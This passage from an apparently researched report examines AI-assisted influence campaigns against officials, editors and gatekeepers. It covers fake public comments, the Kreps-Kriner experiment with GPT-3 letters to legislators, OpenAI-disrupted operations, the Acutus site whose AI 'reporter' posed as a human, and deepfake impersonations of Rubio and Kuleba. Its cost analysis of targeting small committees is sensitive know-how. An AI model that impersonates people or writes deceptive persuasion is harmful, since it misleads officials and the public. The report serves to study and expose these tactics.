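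Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia Matters*, measured effects on ordinary consumers. They chose 60 Spanish cities whose Wikipedia pages were fairly short in Dutch, French, German and Italian, 240 pages in all. For each city, they randomly picked two of the four languages and added about two paragraphs and a photograph to those pages, mostly from the Spanish edition. Spanish hotels record where their guests live, so the researchers could compare, for example, German and French visits to the same city.

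The additions increased hotel nights by about 9% during the tourist season. The increase was about 33% where the page had been very short, and there was none where it had been longer. Hinnosaar and colleagues estimated the average gain at about €160,000 a year for a city. Some of that money probably came from other Spanish cities, but the experiment could not separate new tourists from those who changed destination.

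Editors of Dutch Wikipedia removed all of the study's additions within 24 hours, while 93% of the added text in the other three languages was still in place about four months later. An operator estimating the effect of an addition would therefore have to multiply the effect of a surviving page by the proportion of additions that last. In this study, three-quarters of the 120 planned additions did.

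In all three experiments, the teams added useful and mostly uncontroversial material rather than running an influence operation. Editors had little reason to reject it, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often misleading text would survive. The estimates of the effects of accepted text are more relevant, and may now be too low because chatbots also draw on Wikipedia.

### Why lower costs favour small targets

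AI cuts the cost of writing to one person and to a million people, but small targets benefit more, mainly because writing was never the largest expense in reaching the public.

Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Attracting each person cost about $3.63, while running the model cost about five cents. If the conversations worked as well as those in surveys, with a lasting effect of five points, each additional vote cost $74. Paying people to take part lowered this to between $48 and $53. A free model would barely have changed these costs.

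Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote won through ordinary video advertisements costs $100, but their comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7 per vote. The 50,000 extra votes in the referendum example would then cost between $360,000 and $5 million. For the lower amount, a sponsor could instead spend $30,000 on each of the twelve committee members.

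A campaign that values a vote at $100 and has a 5% chance of winning each person over can spend at most $5 per person, which is too little for months of correspondence. With gatekeepers, the limit depends on how much their decision is worth to the sponsor. Suppose that researching one gatekeeper and writing to them for six months costs $20,000 when a person does it and $200 when an AI agent does most of it. With the same 5% chance of success, the human effort is worthwhile only if the decision is worth more than $400,000, while the AI's effort is worthwhile above $4,000. These prices are invented, but they suggest that the change will be greatest for people like regional editors, volunteer code reviewers and junior advisers, who often weren't worth a lobbyist's salary, as ministers and heads of agencies already were.

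Gatekeepers are also easier to research because many leave a public record of votes, papers, minutes and comments. *Tailored Truths* (2025) suggests that a model could estimate a stranger's starting opinion fairly well from a single post or comment. An operator could use such estimates to find undecided members. Suppose five of the twelve committee members are firmly in favour of the motion, five firmly against and two undecided, each with a 50% chance of voting yes. The motion needs both undecided votes, so it passes 25% of the time. Increasing each undecided member's chance of voting yes by five percentage points raises this to 30%. That is more than a third of the original gain, from contacting a sixth as many people.

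Long correspondence also suits small groups because answering letters is often part of a gatekeeper's job. Most voters would ignore a stranger who kept writing to them about zoning or data formats, but a committee secretary may have to reply. The operator can then learn from each answer and try again, at little extra cost if AI does the writing.

The risk of exposure partly offsets these savings. If each of twelve committee members has an independent 5% chance of recognising the deception and warning the others, the chance that at least one does so is 46%. The committee may then distrust everything from that side, including honest submissions. A mass campaign that loses a few fake accounts can usually replace them.

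Competition could reduce the advantage further. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals, but that a rapid stream of claims might also leave people unable to work out what matters most. If many sponsors send AI-written letters to the same twelve people, each letter will get less attention, and the advantage will shift back towards people the members already know.

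### The case for mass campaigns

Elections have no small group of gatekeepers who decide the outcome. Parties select candidates and courts settle disputes, but a sponsor who wants a different government usually has to change many votes. The expense can be worthwhile because a new government may replace regulators, rewrite their instructions and change the law they apply. A sponsor whose side wins can therefore gain influence over many committees at once, including some it could never have persuaded.

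Public opinion also limits what officials can do between elections. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that can pay to change the distribution of public preferences before a majority decides on a policy. The paper argues that as AI makes persuasion cheaper, public opinion becomes less of a fixed constraint on the elite and more something it can choose. This result is theoretical and assumes that the cost falls. The failure of the eight-week covert chatbot campaign suggests that persuading people who have not chosen to listen is still expensive.

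The argument about officials does not, however, depend on AI being cheap. The New Hampshire experiment suggests that letters from voters can sway legislators. A sponsor who changes voters' minds gets genuine letters, which an investigator cannot discredit as fakes. A real change in public opinion also puts pressure on many officials at once and remains when one leaves office.

Chatbots still have trouble persuading people at scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That many votes would matter only in a very close national contest, but could decide many local ones. The researchers expect the threat to grow if people use chatbots more and come to trust them. They did not test other methods, such as flooding social media, which might be cheaper.

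Gatekeepers can also lose their leverage when audiences bypass them. The Spanish tourism experiment hints at this, since extra text had a large effect on pages with little other content and none on pages that already had plenty. A newspaper editor's decision matters less once readers get their news from video makers or chatbots, and an operator may then achieve more by addressing those readers directly. Regulators are harder to bypass because their rules apply even to people who never listen to them.

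## Can AI-written letters and comments sway legislators and regulators?

Legislators and regulators are easy to reach because they invite the public to write to them, and AI-written letters can pass as letters from the public. In a large 2020 experiment, American state legislators answered AI-written letters almost as often as letters written by people. It is less clear whether such letters have changed a vote or a rule. The closest case is a California air board that rejected limits on gas heaters in 2025 after receiving more than 20,000 emails, but the parties still dispute whether AI wrote any of them.

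### How officials read their mail

Most officials don't read every letter on a controversial subject and rely on staff summaries instead. In The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman from New York recalls that his briefing memos usually included a tally of constituents' emails and phone calls about an upcoming vote. His staff could fairly easily tell printed postcards, automated emails and boilerplate petitions from messages people had written themselves.

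A tally of letters and comments is informative partly because writing them takes effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement depends on this effort, and that officials lose track of what matters to people when AI removes it. Identical wording used to show that a letter had taken little effort, so staff could give form letters less weight without having to decide whether the senders were real.

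Federal agencies must consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments on a proposed rule, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. Marcum and Paine (2026), who read and answered comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. Legally, then, a thousand copies of an argument count as one. The Environmental Protection Agency files comments in a similar way, creating a single record for each mass comment campaign it identifies, as Steven Balla, who studied the practice, told Federal News Network.

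This method depends on recognising the copies. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) defines a mass comment campaign as organisations arranging for large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. If AI words each comment differently, the agency may file one campaign as thousands of separate comments, and staff would then have to read each one in case it contains a new argument.

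The number of comments can also matter politically. Balla notes that a mass campaign may attract attention from the media and members of Congress, who then pressure the agency. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a study of such campaigns, Judge-Lord reports that agencies are more likely to address concerns about who gains and loses from a policy when more people raise them. This correlation may not be causal, because the concerns that many people raise may also be more serious.

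Large campaigns are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine found that comments published on the main federal website, regulations.gov, rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few proposals received most of the comments.

A proposed rule on federal grants in 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge public opinion from comments. News outlets reported 500,000 comments. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the true figure was probably much closer to the roughly 50,000 already posted, because anyone could easily inflate the website's counter, which Marcum and Paine say was possible until recently. Tech Policy Press, however, reported that over 200,000 more comments were awaiting publication. Of about 51,000 posted comments, it found 94% opposed the rule and 6% supported it. Form letters made up about 16% of the total but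 nearly nine in ten of the supportive comments. If a chatbot had reworded each supportive form letter, support would still have been 6%, but it would have looked spontaneous.

### Millions of fake comments before generative AI

Fake comments can be produced without a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 21.7 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, an organised campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of them, and a single college student who supported it produced another 7 million with an automated script.

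According to the advocacy group Free Press, the New York Attorney General's office in 2021 exposed a secret effort by the broadband industry to pay for millions of comments to the FCC. Some of the FCC comments used the names of real people without permission, including people who had died, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018).

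Repeated text exposed the campaigns. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, or about 8 million comments. With a language model, the operators could easily have varied the wording. They would still have needed millions of plausible names, a harder problem that they had already solved without AI.

The FCC repealed the rules, as the industry wanted, but that is weak evidence that the comments worked. The commission had proposed the repeal before it asked for comments, and the student's 7 million messages did not stop it.

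### The experiment on state legislators

Kreps and Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators would find AI-written letters credible if each one was different. They chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each. The researchers gave these 12 letters to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and had it write 100 new letters for each position on each issue.

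The researchers tried to make their emails look ordinary. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that they phoned about 30 legislators' offices to ask how much email arrived each week, so that theirs would not look like spam. They invented senders by combining common American first names and surnames. During 2020 their software sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, roughly five each, alternating between letters written by students and letters written by AI.

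Legislators replied to 17.3% of the student emails and 15.4% of the AI emails, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap was statistically significant but small. If half of the emails were AI-written, the roughly 16,000 AI emails received about 300 fewer replies than the student emails did.

| Issue | Replies to AI letters compared with student letters |
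|---|---|
| Gun control, health care | Virtually the same |
| Education | Higher, but not significantly |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about four points at most |

Some offices noticed something was wrong. One AI letter introduced its author as "Rebecca Johnson" and then as a single father. The legislator who received it agreed with the letter's view on guns and asked for a meeting, but also asked whether the name was right. After the researchers revealed the experiment, several legislators explained what had made them suspicious. Some ignored any email that did not identify the writer as a local resident. Others had districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to raise suspicion. A legislator from a less affluent district said his constituents "write like they talk", and the AI letters were too formal.

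Most of these clues concern the sender's connection to the district. The students' letters did not come from real constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter. It shows that GPT-3 could write almost as credibly as a politically engaged student, but it did not compare either with genuine letters from constituents.

Kreps and Kriner quote two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. The New Republic quotes the same two letters with the labels reversed. One of the accounts must be wrong, but nothing in either letter makes the mistake obvious.

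Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that a letter was credible, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message. That seems fair, but a polite reply, possibly written by an assistant, does not mean that anyone changed their mind. More than 80% of both the AI-written and the human-written letters got no reply, and legislators may have doubted them or just had too much mail. Daniel Bergan's New Hampshire experiment, in which emails from supporters made legislators more likely to back a bill, suggests that credible letters can change votes. Nobody has combined the two designs by sending AI-written letters and then recording the votes.

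The results probably understate what AI can do now. GPT-3 has been obsolete for years, and a current model would rarely make the "Rebecca Johnson" mistake or leave out a local school. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that an operator could take names from a voter or marketing database instead of inventing them. A legislator who checked the name would then find a real constituent.

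### The South Coast air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to encourage manufacturers to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric ones. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have required electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with fees on the gas appliances that companies still sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

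Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired a Washington company called CiviClick to organise opposition. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He has not said who paid for the campaign. CiviClick advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company contacted more than half a million people from its database and generated over 20,000 messages. An item on the board's agenda normally attracts fewer than ten comments.

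On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. The emails had already made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, although the platform may simply have forwarded them.

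The district's cybersecurity team then contacted about 175 of the supposed senders (172, by Takemura's count) to ask whether they had written or authorised the messages. Of the five who answered, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the letters. The Los Angeles Times made the case public in February 2026 in an investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Both claims in that headline, that AI wrote the comments and that they changed the result, are disputed.

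Clevinger confirmed to both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick offers AI tools for personalising messages, but said the company did not use them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of his denial. The district found the emails' language and metadata suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written the emails. CiviClick's records could probably settle the question, but an investigator would have to demand them.

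At least three of the people named in the emails say they did not consent. Only five people answered, which is too few to conclude that 60% of the 20,000 letters were unauthorised. Even if those five were a random sample, their answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, since someone who discovers a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. Consent matters whether or not AI was involved, because a forged letter misrepresents a constituent's opinion.

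Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said in a sponsored trade article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he has a commercial interest in that claim. The vote was close enough for a small effect to matter, since the rules would have had seven votes in favour if two opponents had switched sides.

But the board also faced other pressure. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. According to Takemura, Southern California Gas and its allies spread misleading information about the rules and encouraged mayors to object. The region's senior federal prosecutor warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about costs. The vote alone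 therefore cannot show how much the emails contributed. Interviews with the seven members who voted against the rules, or records of what their staff told them about public opinion, would be better evidence.

### Similar campaigns elsewhere

The consent problem has also appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. A group called the Common Sense Coalition used the Speak4 platform to email the board of another air district, which was considering pollution rules. Sierra Club (2026) says the members of the business group behind the coalition include Chevron, Phillips 66 and an oil industry association. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, called his letter forged. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign did not use any, according to a correction in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

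In 2025, county commissioners in North Carolina received CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two commissioners wrote back to people they took to be constituents, who had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. In Kreps and Kriner's experiment, a reply was a sign that the deception had worked, but in North Carolina the replies exposed it because the names belonged to real people whom the commissioners could reach. An operator who uses real names therefore passes a check that the senders exist, but risks exposure if an official contacts them.

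Officials in Ohio have also faced seemingly fake comments against clean energy, and some people there want a crackdown, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). These cases all concern energy or air pollution. Such tactics may be most common on these issues, or these may just be the issues where environmental groups and journalists have looked for them.

### Investigations and a new law in California

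On 18 March 2026, 22 California state and local officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. The district was considering a secure comment portal and other ways to verify senders.

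Legislation moved faster, with Cabaldon introducing a bill, SB 1159, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The bill passed its final votes in August by 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September. Its main changes, based on the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), are that AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking, and that it is illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has submitted something to a government agency. People may still use AI for their own letters, as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would.

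The first change may achieve little. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) notes that no agency treated AI systems as people anyway. The ban on false representation is more useful, but it applies only to someone who uses AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails, even if all of them were unauthorised. Prosecutors would have to rely on older laws against fraud or identity theft. The state's existing bot law may not help either, since the committee describes it as covering deception to sell something or to influence a vote in an election.

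The law is also difficult to enforce. It lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The committee describes that requirement as covering audio, images and video, so it doesn't help agencies check emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials might have to question people about how they wrote their comments, or might dismiss genuine comments as artificial. Oakland Privacy also noted that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, so an unverifiable name doesn't prove that a comment is fake.

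Federal agencies have so far relied on guidance. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that agencies let people report comments falsely submitted in their names and ask to have them removed. In October 2026 it requested public input on how agencies process comments.

### Genuine letters written with AI

Much AI-written mail will come from real people who believe what they send. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds on which a neighbour could object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. The couple who built it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. Such a tool makes it easier for people without a lawyer or much free time to use their existing right to object.

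Objector may also influence officials more than 20,000 similar emails would. An agency can discount the number of comments it receives, but it still has to consider each relevant argument, and Objector is designed to find those. A few dozen well-founded objections from real residents could delay a project without deceiving anyone. But if thousands of people use such tools, officials could face the overload that Wagner described, even without a sponsor trying to exhaust them.

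Officials may respond by giving all written comments less weight. Kriner expects legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings and to discount the volume of mail. Kreps is fairly relaxed about this, arguing that democratic institutions adapted to the move from paper letters to email, which may have been a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3. Plummer is more worried. He thinks AI comments will make all comments less credible and new safeguards will discourage people from writing.

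That adjustment would harm some people more than others. Town meetings favour people who can attend, and Kriner himself says they mostly attract those who feel most strongly. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, says online comments widened access for carers, shift workers and disabled people. A company with a lobbyist loses little if officials stop trusting the messages they receive, because the lobbyist can ask for a meeting.

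## How are individual officials, analysts and advocates targeted?

A personal approach aims to start a relationship with one person who has a vote, inside knowledge or a respected name, whereas someone who arranges 20,000 emails to an air board wants the staff to notice the volume. The operator chooses a target, builds a profile, makes a credible first contact, keeps up an exchange and then asks for something. AI can do part of the work at every stage, but most of the evidence comes from the early ones. Investigators have found many profiles and draft messages, but very few people who fell for an approach.

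### Choosing a target and building a profile

Much of the research done before contacting a target is routine. In an operation that OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", ChatGPT users who were probably in China asked which American states have the most federal agencies and officials. They also asked about the past interviews and interests of individual Americans, including hosts at the broadcaster Voice of America. ChatGPT answered from public sources. A search engine would have found most of the same material, so AI mainly saved time, especially for people working in a second language.

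GoLaxy, a government-aligned Chinese technology company, appears to have built profiles on a much larger scale. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal company documents leaked to them. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the documents show that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and of over 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The company reportedly used AI to mine social media profiles and create fake personas that adapted their messages to particular audiences. The researchers wrote that the system's content seemed authentic and avoided detection.

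GoLaxy has denied the claims. Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Vanderbilt has since released them as an archive, which Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* introduces. A company's internal documents may still exaggerate what its product can do.

GoLaxy allegedly ran campaigns in Taiwan before the 2024 election and in Hong Kong to counter opposition to the 2020 national security law. But no evidence has emerged that it used the American profiles to contact or influence anyone. The documents mention a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its first such model months after the Taiwanese election. GoLaxy must therefore have used older tools in both campaigns, so the results are weak evidence of what the newer system can do.

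A profile is weak evidence of a plan to deceive, since lobbyists and journalists also keep files on members of Congress. A detailed profile would not necessarily make an argument much more convincing either, since tailoring added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Profiles may be more useful for getting a reply, because a busy person is more likely to answer a message that refers to their own work.

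### Offers from false consultancies

The users behind Silver Lining Playbook put their research into emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong company that advised clients on geopolitics. Its website had an "Our Team" page, and several LinkedIn profiles matched the names listed there. The emails invited state officials, and policy analysts in business and finance, to give paid advice online.

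ChatGPT mainly helped make the offers sound professional and personal. The users asked for emails that cited the recipient's government experience as proof of their fit for the role. In one case, they uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and had the model work the details into the email. The offers promised good pay, bonuses and confidentiality and always proposed an early video call, but gave few details about the work.

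One user, claiming to be a novice who needed simple instructions, also asked how to install software that can swap faces during a live video call. Such software could help someone keep up a false identity after the first email, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used it on a target.

OpenAI could not establish whether the users had sent the emails, and it found no evidence of replies. It inferred that the users were in mainland China from their working hours and their use of simplified Chinese characters, since people in Hong Kong normally use traditional ones. Some of the requests could have come from an ordinary recruiter, so OpenAI based its conclusion that the users may have been trying to recruit informants on the false company, the vague work and the interest in government.

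The intention is clearer in "VAGue Focus", an earlier operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its operators, also probably in China, posed as staff of two news organisations and of a Turkish consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. They described these bodies in their prompts as fronts for collecting intelligence. They had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic and financial policy, and offers to buy classified documents. They also used it to polish letters to a US senator about a nomination to the administration, though OpenAI could not confirm that they sent any.

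VAGue Focus accounts publicly messaged journalists and researchers on X. OpenAI thought, based on how the operators used ChatGPT, that they had limited success in getting answers. That inference is reasonable, since people who need help writing English would probably also want help with the replies, but they could have translated the replies with another tool. The operation was small, with nine known X accounts and one website, and its marketing material claimed far greater capabilities than OpenAI observed.

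Both operations resemble a method that governments already warn about, in which foreign intelligence services pose as consulting firms or recruiters on professional networks and offer paid work to people with government experience. In April 2025, US counterintelligence agencies and the FBI issued guidance on the online targeting of current and former federal employees. OpenAI also cites warnings from Australia and Britain. Real firms pay specialists for their time too, so an unexpected offer is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI suggests that genuine recruiters usually move more slowly, offer ordinary pay and give job details that a candidate can check.

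This method worked before generative AI. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence, had posted job advertisements in the name of a real American consultancy. According to US prosecutors, he received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from military and government personnel with security clearances. He paid some of his contacts, including an army officer working at the Pentagon, to write reports. The lack of known replies to Nimbus Hub is therefore weak evidence that such offers fail. AI could let one person pursue many more targets than Yeo did, though Yeo found candidates just by advertising.

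### Keeping up a long exchange

Gaining someone's trust usually takes more than one message, and a human operator can maintain only a limited number of friendships at once. An AI can remember what each person said, stay in character and reply in fluent English at any hour. No public case shows an AI doing this with an official for months, so the best evidence comes from ordinary fraud.

OpenAI found a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist began each conversation and sent the man to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated replies built his trust. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him for larger and larger payments. The scammers' own records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could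 not verify those figures.

The scam suggests that AI can help a small staff run many deceptive relationships at once. Officials would probably be harder to deceive. The men had answered an advertisement for a dating service and wanted to keep talking, while an official who receives an unsolicited offer may have no reason to reply. An official can also ask colleagues about a supposed consultant, while someone using an escort service may be too embarrassed to ask anyone.

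OpenAI banned accounts whose behaviour matched that of North Korean workers who seek remote jobs under false identities. The users had ChatGPT answer interviewers' questions during live job interviews. Similar help could let someone posing as a consultant discuss interest rates or export controls with a specialist, at least for a while.

### The reporter who did not exist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy campaign group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen asked for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston found it odd that the email already contained the article's full title, that its framing was loaded and that Chen offered only a written interview.

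Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. The site's public code contained a form for creating articles, with fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", and a button to generate a draft. An AI detector classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written. People seem to have done little checking. Half of the articles went from the first correction to the last in 44 seconds or less, and the operators published 42 that the site's automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

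Chen emailed other people too. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that he wrote to the campaign group in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave Acutus his views on skills-based hiring, then wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have helped a production of "independent journalists". Eight days after the Acutus article appeared, a bill on skills-based hiring was heading to the floor of the House of Representatives.

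Fuller is the clearest example of a deceived target in these cases. His post shows that he misunderstood what Acutus was, but the claim that he corresponded with software is Johnston's inference from the code and from Chen's email to Calvin. The deception gave the operators a respected name for their article, but there is no sign that it changed Fuller's opinions.

Acutus also pressured an advocate through his clients. John Sherman, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risk. An Acutus article listed the clients of his separate video and consulting business and said Acutus had asked each one whether it would keep working with him. The article claimed that one client "privately indicated" it no longer worked with him. Acutus is the only source for that claim, and the client may have left for another reason.

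Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no traffic or social media engagement and published no new articles after Johnston's investigation. That would be a failure for a mass campaign, but an email asking a client about a controversial contractor can do damage even if nobody reads the article. The site's main value may have been to make such emails look like journalism. The operators also seem to have wanted AI systems to read the site, because it had files meant for chatbots and gave their web crawlers permission to copy it. Nobody has shown that chatbots repeated its claims.

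### Who was behind Acutus?

The evidence points most directly to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes, published a surprising amount about New Hampshire and Maine, and supported causes that matched the interests of Novus's clients. Novus was probably involved, but none of this proves that it owned or ran the site.

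The link to OpenAI is more distant. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have donated $25 million to the fund. Landymore calls these links circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. He asked the company about them but had received no answer when he published.

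In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that it had not known about Acutus, that an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. If that is accurate, the fund was indirectly connected to Acutus but did not order or approve the approaches to advocates.

OpenAI denies any role in the work of the fund Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), it said that it had given no money to such funds, that it does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see what it does, and that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing. But according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Nathan Leamer, who runs the fund's sister organisation Build American AI, wrote in a May 2026 message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project.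 Leading the Future said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had not donated to Build American AI.

Even if Leamer was right about the money, that would not show that OpenAI knew about Acutus. Build American AI later admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. With so many contractors involved, a sponsor may not know, or may prefer not to know, what is being done for its benefit.

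### Impersonating senior officials

Someone who impersonates a known official can exploit trust that an invented consultant or reporter would have to earn. In June 2025 an unknown person used the messaging app Signal to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post, the impostor used AI to imitate his voice and writing style. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department thought the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts were not very sophisticated and had failed.

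Impersonating someone on a live call is harder than leaving a voicemail in a cloned voice because the target can ask questions. In September 2024, an impostor posing as Dmytro Kuleba held a live video call with Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Kuleba had left office as Ukraine's foreign minister about two weeks earlier. Cardin had met the real Kuleba, and the face and voice matched what he remembered. He became suspicious when the caller pressed him on political questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

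The imitation deceived Cardin, an experienced senator, for part of the conversation. If he had answered the caller's questions, the caller might have obtained an embarrassing recording or learned something about his position. No public account shows that Cardin gave away anything important.

Impostors can also use an official's authority to frighten people. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described operations that impersonated American officials to intimidate critics of the Chinese government. A dissident in the United States may be more alarmed by a threat that seems to come from local authorities than by one from Beijing.

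### How many approaches succeeded?

| Case | Contact with targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy's American profiles | None known | None known |
| Silver Lining Playbook | Unconfirmed | No known replies |
| VAGue Focus | Public messages on X; private messages unconfirmed | Apparently few replies |
| The Wire by Acutus | Emails to advocates and at least one academic | Fuller gave an interview; Johnston exposed the site after Calvin forwarded his email |
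| False Rubio | At least five people | Failed, according to a US official |
| False Kuleba | A live video call | Cardin was deceived for part of the call |

AI can produce the materials for a personal approach, and several groups have tried to use them. Fuller and Cardin are the only targets in this section known to have been deceived, and neither is known to have changed a decision as a result. The number of successes may be higher. OpenAI can see a user draft an email but not the recipient's inbox, and a person who never discovers the deception cannot report it. Officials who discover it may keep quiet out of embarrassment, especially if they accepted money.

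Cardin became suspicious because the fake Kuleba pushed too hard for an answer, and Johnston doubted Chen partly because he could find no trace online of such a reporter at Acutus. Neither a more realistic face nor better writing would have fixed these problems. A more patient operator could have spent months on harmless conversation before asking for anything, or built up a public record for the reporter, and AI makes both easier.

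## Do editors and fact-checkers let planted material through?

Editors at small and medium-sized outlets have repeatedly published articles by invented writers, and those articles seem to have spread further than the same operators' social media posts. Fact-checkers are harder to use this way because their job is to reject false claims. One Russian campaign gets round this by asking them to debunk fakes it made.

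### Operations that tried both routes

Several influence operations have pitched articles to editors while also posting on social media. The same operators promote the same cause in both places, so comparing the articles with the posts gives a rough idea of what an editor's acceptance adds.

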